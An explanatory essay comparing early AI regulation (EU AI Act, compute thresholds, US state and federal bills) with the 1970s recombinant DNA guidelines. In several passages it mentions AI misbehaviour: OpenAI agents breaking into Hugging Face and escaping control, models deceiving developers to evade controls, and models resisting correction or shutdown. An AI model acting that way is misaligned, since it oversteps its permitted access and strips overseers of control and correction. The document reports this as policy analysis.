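Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite their own rules at any time. A law takes years to pass and is hard to correct, but a government can fine a company that ignores it. The European Union (EU) began drafting its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and then had to fit the models behind ChatGPT into a text that wasn't written for them. In California and New York, legislators made safety policies compulsory after developers had already written their own.

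### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to address "risks of specific uses of AI". The proposal sorted uses into four levels of risk. It would ban a few, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would require risk management, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes would need labels, and most other uses would face no new requirements.

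This scheme works when a system has a known purpose. If a company sells a program that screens job applicants, an official can look up that use in the list. A general-purpose model has no such entry, because customers can use the same model to screen applicants, write software or ask about viruses. The proposal's first article, which the Council of the EU circulated for comment, listed banned practices, high-risk systems, transparency and market monitoring as the law's subjects, but did not mention general-purpose models. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements, even though only the model's maker knew how it had trained the model.

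The practice already existed in 2021. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, since 2020. But it was still a niche product, so leaving it out was an understandable mistake.

### Before and after ChatGPT

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, noticed the gap fairly early. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the chair, circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them. France took the chair in 2022 and reversed this, proposing duties for general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but diplomats had settled the text in November. The governments showed some foresight in seeing that the models mattered, but they still regulated them by their possible uses.

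CSIS, an American think tank, writes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that after ChatGPT the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act to address generative models". In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the models themselves, regardless of their use. Deployment practice drove that change, but politics then determined how heavy the duties would be. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

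The compromise came in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including by attacking it.

A model falls into the systemic-risk group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because there was no agreed way to measure this, the legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, unless Parliament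 or the Council objects. This revision rule is better than most, although the Act sets no date by which the Commission must use it.

### What 10^25 operations meant

For a language model, training compute is easy to estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

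A developer can do this calculation before training begins and without judging whether the model is dangerous. Both are large advantages for a rule written early, and none of the capability thresholds in company policies has either.

In December 2023 the threshold roughly matched the scale of GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. By Epoch's estimates, only a handful of models had reached the threshold by then, including Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 and Inflection-2, which was almost exactly at the threshold.

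By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above the threshold. It thought another 22 fell below it but couldn't rule them out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Steady exponential growth from 33 to that range would put the number at roughly 55 to 85 now. This is only a rough guide, because the two groups may count models differently.

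The largest training runs have also far exceeded the threshold. The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has them growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have had to rise about 97-fold (4.6³) in the three years since the deal, to around 10^27, to keep its position relative to the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that regulators using such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the figure.

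Raising the threshold isn't obviously right, though. Developers get more capability out of each operation every year, so a new model trained with 10^25 operations is probably much more capable than GPT-4 was. If GPT-4's abilities were worth a safety test in 2023, they still are. But if the aim was to monitor the few most advanced models, the threshold is now far too low. In 2023 nobody had to choose between testing every model with GPT-4's abilities and monitoring only the most advanced, because the same few models fit both descriptions. The Act's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, which suggests the second aim.

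The threshold also misses models it should arguably catch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, that rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. R1 was closer to the frontier than most of the models above the threshold. R1 fits the warning from Bengio and colleagues that a training threshold doesn't count the computing a model does when it answers.

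Outsiders can't easily check a developer's figure either, so in practice the Commission has to rely on developers to report themselves. Where a developer publishes too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in its tests. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a model with published figures, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true number was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold.

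So the threshold lost its original meaning within about two years because of how the technology developed, as the co-evolution view predicts. The damage was limited because crossing it triggers tests and reports rather than a ban.

### The Code of Practice

The Act required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but left the method to a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can more easily show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

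That chapter requires each signatory to write a safety framework, as several had already been doing for up to two years. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for developers who want to comply. It covers four risks that signatories must always analyse: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached, and estimates when they will reach it. METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe the tiers or their safeguards.

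In effect, the EU requires companies to write rules early but lets them decide the content. The list of four risks constrains them a little. For example, OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own policy, but the legal-compliance document it published in May 2026 covers harmful manipulation.

Even the procedural parts needed interpretation. The Code requires a company to divide responsibility for risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Fifteen months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained what this means, with a detailed checklist that drew on best practice in other safety-critical industries. Rule-writers can borrow from older fields when they assign responsibility, but they can't do the same when they set a capability threshold.

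The Commission couldn't enforce any of the duties on general-purpose models for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, The Next Web). The unit responsible for the evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

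The EU's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI took effect days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

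It is less clear how far the Act applies to models that a developer uses only internally. Its general duties cover models that a company places on the EU market, a condition that suits products better than internal systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. Much of the trouble in 2026 began before release, so the question will probably have to be settled soon.

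### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to start six days later. The Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for those inside other products, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

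These duties were central to the 2021 proposal. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed their delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcement, which were due in August 2025. The delay is less damning for a law written early than it looks, because the legislators had misjudged the speed of European administration, which they could have learned about without any experience of AI.

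EU legislators corrected two of the AI Act's rules because practice had shown problems with them. The Act had required all companies that make or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood them. Companies reported that this didn't suit all of them, so they must now take measures that support such understanding. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", because systems that merely improved convenience or efficiency could have counted as high-risk under the old wording.

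Politics also mattered. The official aim was simplification, and European leaders worried about falling behind in AI. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes an exemption for AI in machinery to lobbying by Siemens, ASML and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, but a wiki is weak evidence for this claim.

The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material and those that create sexual images of real people without their consent, often called nudification apps. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, called it "a key part of the Parliament's mandate", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

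The ban was a response to practice. The legislators cited the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems since they had adopted the Act, and the drafting reflects that experience. The ban covers systems built to produce such images, as the obvious rule would, but it also covers a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it produce them and its maker hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent this. It doesn't cover virtual fitting rooms, medical imaging or drawings that nobody would take for a photograph.

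A supporter of early rules can fairly object that none of this had to wait until 2026. DeepNude, a commercial nudification app, appeared in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal. The 2021 proposal required labels on deepfakes, but a label does not help a person whose classmates are sharing a fake nude picture of her. A ban on apps built to make such pictures would have been easy to write at the time, and the harder rules for general image generators could have followed.

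### Promises made in Seoul

While the EU was finishing its law, governments were asking companies for voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They included the leading American developers as well as Mistral, Samsung, Naver and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

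Twelve of the 20 companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks were on METR's list of published frameworks in March 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI, which met the deadline only with a draft and finished it in August. METR's count was still twelve that December. IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing. Sixty percent is a respectable result for a promise that nobody could enforce, and the twelve include nearly all the Western companies that were training the largest models.

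Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The framework named "critical capability levels" in four areas: autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training, a schedule much like Anthropic's first one.

The second version of DeepMind's framework, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability and added a section on models that might deceive their developers. DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic made its promises conditional on what other developers did in early 2026.

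In the third version, published in September 2025, DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research, and covered models that might resist attempts to correct or shut them down. The EU Code had named harmful manipulation as a risk two months earlier. DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research, but both the research and the Code may have contributed.

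These revisions mostly expanded the list of risks covered and widened the scope. But a published framework doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it published no safety documentation for about three weeks, explaining that the release was experimental. A group of British legislators later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

### Scoring the frameworks

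In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so a good part of the gap came from companies not adopting practices that others already used. Almost no company had given a number for how much risk it would accept, said at what capability it would pause development, or described a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

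The standard is harsh. Aviation and nuclear power base their risk figures on decades of accident data, so a tolerable probability of catastrophe can't mean the same thing in a young field. The researchers also scored texts rather than conduct, so such a score would not reflect OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which went beyond anything in its framework, or its missed alerts, which fell short of its own rules.

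The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, uses a broader method, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on evidence about their conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. Both exercises found even the best frameworks mediocre, though they differ in almost every other way.

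### California and New York

After Governor Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, California's legislators passed a more modest law, Senate Bill 53, which has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Unlike the earlier bill, the law does not prohibit the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

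New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in a single year. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The prohibition had never been tried, so its removal was the result of politics rather than experience with the rule. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

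Both state laws define a critical safety incident in a way that is already outdated. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares them with a federal draft from June 2026. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. Whether California's definition covers that episode depends largely on whether the escape counts as deception, which is arguable. The reporting duty needs fixing because it may not cover the most serious incident of its first year. The federal drafters had dropped the requirement of actual harm a month before the break-in, so the problem was foreseeable.

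California's legislators expected their definitions to become outdated, so they required the state's technology department to review them and recommend changes every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. The department can't make the changes itself, but the EU's threshold has no such scheduled review.

### Whether procedure is enough

These laws can be criticised for regulating only procedure. A company can comply fully by publishing a weak framework and following it. Senate Bill 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise in February 2026, and nothing in the law prevented this. Penalising companies for breaking their own rules may also encourage them to promise less. OpenAI puts its more ambitious promises in its Preparedness Framework rather than in the document it wrote for regulators, though that may just be sensible drafting.

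The reply, which follows Casper and colleagues, is that procedure is the part legislators can get right early. The European record gives this some support. Legislators postponed the detailed duties for high-risk systems, which depended on standards that didn't exist. The duties to test, document and report on general-purpose models entered the draft much later but applied on the planned date. Judging by how often Anthropic and OpenAI amended their own capability thresholds, a legislature that had written such thresholds into law in 2023 would have had to amend them almost every year.

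But some procedural provisions become outdated much faster than others. Writing a duty to publish a framework requires almost no knowledge of AI. A compute threshold and a definition of a reportable incident are also procedural, but both went wrong within about two years because they depended on assumptions about the technology. Legislators can set the duty early but should expect to revise the thresholds and definitions.

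Procedural rules also do little unless somebody reads the documents they require. Publishing the companies' frameworks was useful because it allowed SaferAI to score them. But a regulator can act on a bad framework only if it has enough staff to judge it and the power to demand a better one. The EU regulator now has that power but only 36 staff.

### The federal bills

Congress debated for most of 2026 whether to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and added tiers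 of duties based on how much a developer spends.

House members responded to the Hugging Face incident within days, unveiling a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By September, senators were negotiating a draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither proposal led to a vote. Of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer, none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

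*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for Transformer, compares the three serious bills under consideration by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a large change since June.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer needs before release | Limits on the pace of development |
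|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard, though the government could block the model | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards | The regulator could set them |

The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the procedural laws of 2025. Government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, which would close the gap left by California's definition of "deploy". The regulator could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but they mainly criticize its timing, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Legislators would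 be setting rules in early 2027 for models that companies will train in the second half of 2028.

No bill has passed either chamber of Congress. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on December 3. A new Congress begins in January, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse.

The executive branch is moving faster than Congress. In the spring, President Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model or how voluntary the reviews would be. In December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's licences as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing. The White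 House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If they do, the audits will start before Congress has voted on any rules for them.

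## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to the early 1980s

The biologists who wrote the first rules for recombinant DNA started from an easier position than Congress, which is now debating rules for an AI industry that already earns billions. Their position was easier because in 1973 nobody sold anything made with the technique and only a few laboratories could use it.

The technique depends on restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sites. Some leave "sticky" ends, so two pieces cut by the same enzyme will join even if they come from different species. A biologist can cut open a plasmid (a small loop of DNA found in bacteria), add foreign DNA and put the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. This gives biologists a large supply of a gene to study, and sometimes the bacterium makes the gene's product, such as human insulin. Talbot, in *Development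 of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the total, so the altered bacteria were not equal mixtures of two species.

Much of the early work took place at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. In 1972, Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon used to join two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Ten years later, thousands of laboratories were using the technique.

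### From one postponed experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to bacterial genes. A later step would have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and it can make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn. Donald Fredrickson tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy that followed.

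Millions of people had received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines, so some evidence about the virus already existed. When about 100 scientists met in January 1973 to discuss tumour viruses, the available records suggested no change in the recipients' cancer rates. But these records were of little help in predicting what a gut bacterium carrying the virus's genes might do.

Berg's decision restrained only his own laboratory. Time's *Doomsday* reported that by early 1974 scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same type of tumour virus experiment, and that Berg was "really shocked". Anthropic later described a similar problem when it explained why it couldn't promise to pause alone. The biologists dealt with theirs by getting everyone to stop at once.

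The safety norms for recombinant DNA began at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, where Boyer described the new splicing method. Two participants asked for a discussion of its hazards, and on the last morning those attending voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. In the letter, the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, warned that biologists might eventually create hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They asked the Academy to set up a committee, which Berg agreed to lead.

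In July 1974 the committee called for a moratorium, meaning an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- Making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they didn't already have, or new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature.
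- Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The 1974 letter "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early in 1975.

This was a very good early norm in some respects. A scientist could tell whether an experiment was on the list without measuring anything, and the halt was to last only until people had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research.

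Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, wished the signers had been less pompous. But scientists universally observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped some of his experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo arguing for stricter limits.

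### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose the scientists for their expertise. About 90 came from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended.

One working group had drafted detailed rules for work with bacteria and plasmids. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted the moratorium lifted without such rules, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to keeping bacteria inside it. This idea did the most to break the deadlock. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained legal liability to the scientists, which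 seems to have encouraged them to settle the matter themselves.

The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five opposed the final text.

The principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

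| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Also safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols, and no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Also gloves, lower air pressure than outside, and weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Also air locks, showers, treatment of all waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

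They advised against some experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

The weak point was the estimate of risk, which the Asilomar scientists admitted would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They wanted protection to be strongest at the start and expected to move experiments up or down the scale as they learned more. Asilomar therefore partly fits both views. The scientists set rules before most of the practice existed, which is consistent with the ex ante view, but they wrote them as a first draft, which is consistent with the co-evolution view. NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

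### The 1976 Guidelines

On June 23, 1976, NIH replaced the interim rules with its own Guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged. Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) explains how they worked.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory run with standard precautions. P2 added safety cabinets for some work, and P3 kept the whole laboratory at lower air pressure so that air flowed inward. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, with further barriers around the cabinets.

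A separate scale covered biological containment for experiments in *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with plasmids or phages (viruses that infect bacteria) that were unlikely to spread. EK2 meant versions that scientists had weakened further, for instance by making the bacteria depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than about one in 100 million bacteria would preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 systems also had to pass tests in animals.

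The Guidelines called for both types of containment because weak bacteria gave good protection against small accidents, but physical barriers were still needed against large spills. At a survival rate of one in 100 million, if a scientist accidentally swallowed 1,000 EK2 bacteria, the expected number of survivors would be 0.00001. But 10 litres of dense culture can contain about 10 trillion bacteria, and if someone poured all of that down a drain untreated, about 100,000 would survive.

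NIH banned six categories of experiment for the time being. They included the experiments that the Asilomar participants had advised against, as well as spreading antibiotic resistance in ways that could make a drug useless, making some plant diseases worse, and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment.

The British banned nothing outright and let minimum rules develop case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code. In Kaplow's terms, the Americans put more effort into deciding the answers in advance, and they then had many more answers to correct.

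NIH was open about how little evidence it had. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) states that confidence in the Guidelines "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists".

### One experiment under two sets of rules

Suppose a biologist wants to find a human gene by cutting up all the DNA in a human cell and putting the fragments into E. coli K-12. This is called a shotgun experiment, because the biologist doesn't know in advance which fragments each bacterium will receive.

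At Asilomar, scientists had rated such experiments with primate DNA, including human DNA, as moderate risk. Under the 1976 Guidelines, the biologist needed either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the only real option was a P4 laboratory, and few existed. NIH worried that human DNA might contain hidden viruses, or genes that would affect people if a gut bacterium carried them.

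Biologists could qualify for less strict containment. If a biologist first purified the desired gene to 99 percent and showed that the DNA contained nothing harmful, the requirement fell by one step, for instance from P4 to P3 with the same bacteria. Once the biologist had isolated a harmless bacterial clone from the shotgun experiment and studied it thoroughly, work on it could move to P2 with ordinary K-12. The rules were strictest when the biologist knew least, which seems sensible.

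In August 1981 the same biologist could do the whole experiment in an ordinary laboratory, without special bacteria or NIH approval, because the agency had exempted nearly all work with K-12 the month before.

### The evidence that moved the rules

In June 1977, experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess the risks of K-12. They agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Causing an epidemic takes many traits, such as the ability to settle in the gut, resist the body's defences and spread to other people. After decades in laboratories, K-12 settled poorly in the gut, and one foreign gene would not supply the other traits.

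Another possibility was that K-12 would pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut. The Guidelines already required plasmids that could not transfer themselves. With some of these, transfer was usually undetectable under conditions like those in nature, so the evidence was reassuring, but it depended on the plasmid used.

The Falmouth consensus drew on old knowledge as well as new. Anderson and another British scientist had already presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to spread plasmids to other gut bacteria. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, the NIH director, regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not involved more experts on infection. They could have corrected part of the mistake in 1975 by consulting such experts, without waiting for years of practice. This weakens the case as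 evidence for the co-evolution view, since some of what looks like learning from experience was late consultation.

NIH also wanted a direct test. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a small leak should be detectable. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and phages, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth or injection. Then they checked the mice for antibodies, which would reveal an infection.

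None of the mice that received bacteria carrying the plasmids became infected. The viral DNA did infect mice when the researchers cut it back out of the plasmids and injected it, so the bacteria had not damaged the DNA. Some phages carrying two copies of the viral DNA end to end could also cause infection when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself. The results, published in 1979, suggested that putting a virus's genes into K-12 made them far less infectious. But the experiments covered only one virus, and the infections from phages showed that the risk was not always zero.

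This study shows how a strict rule can delay the evidence of whether it is needed. NIH's rules required the researchers to use scarce high-containment facilities, and in May 1977 opponents sued to block the study. In March 1978 a court refused to stop it. NIH had already relaxed the Guidelines once before the results were published, so the published study could have supported only the later changes.

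### Two and a half frozen years

The 1976 Guidelines called for a review at least once a year but contained no procedure for making changes. Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

Relaxing unnecessary rules took NIH a long time and a lot of work. Its advisory committee began redrafting them in January 1977. The agency published a proposal that September, held a hearing in December, published another proposal in July 1978 and held another hearing in September. Meanwhile it had to complete an environmental impact statement and defend itself in court. Fredrickson estimated that he spent at least half of his working time on the subject from 1976 to 1978.

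The new version took effect in January 1979 and finally included a working revision rule. Anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public, and a named official then published a decision. After that, the Guidelines changed about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main steps:

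| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for most experiments, and none for those with the least potential hazard |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments, and many scientists had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment and simpler notification for more experiments |
| July 1981 | Exemption for K-12 and a few other systems |
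| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory, with advance review of certain experiments |

About 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the July 1981 change exempted roughly that share of the research at once. The exact share is a little uncertain because a few kinds of K-12 work, such as work with genes for powerful toxins, were not exempted.

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had called for caution as an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and making the Guidelines voluntary. The committee rejected this in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for an alternative by the biologist Susan Gottesman that kept the Guidelines binding on institutions with NIH funding.

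Some parts of the norm changed much more than others. NIH's definition of recombinant DNA, which set the scope, had not changed by 1990. The idea of matching containment to risk also survived. Most of NIH's revisions were to its estimates of how risky each experiment was, which it nearly always lowered. This fits the co-evolution view's prediction that triggers and measurements will change most, and that new knowledge will drive the changes.

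### Was the caution worth it?

Berg and Singer have defended starting cautiously and relaxing the rules as evidence arrived. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, largely agreed in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Walters thought Asilomar and the committee had set research back by two or three years at most, and that the main fault in 1976 was the lack of a procedure for revising the rules rather than the strict starting point.

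A delay of two or three years is small if the danger might have been serious. It matters more to a patient who needed a drug that arrived later, though nobody has shown how much the rules delayed any particular drug. Fredrickson argued that people should judge Asilomar by what its participants knew in 1975, not by later benefits or the absence of disasters. That seems fair to the participants, but the absence of a disaster limits what we can learn from the case about whether early rules work. K-12 turned out to be harmless, so the rules never had to contain the kind of dangerous organism people feared.

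### What the scientists left out

The historians and social scientists Sheldon Krimsky, Susan Wright and J. Benjamin Hurlbut have criticised the scientists for narrowing the debate to laboratory safety. They argue that the people who wanted to do the research also decided which questions about it to debate, and left out weapons, ethics and commerce.

The record supports much of this. When Baltimore opened the conference, he set aside the topics of biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Members of Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that scientists could not wisely regulate the work alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

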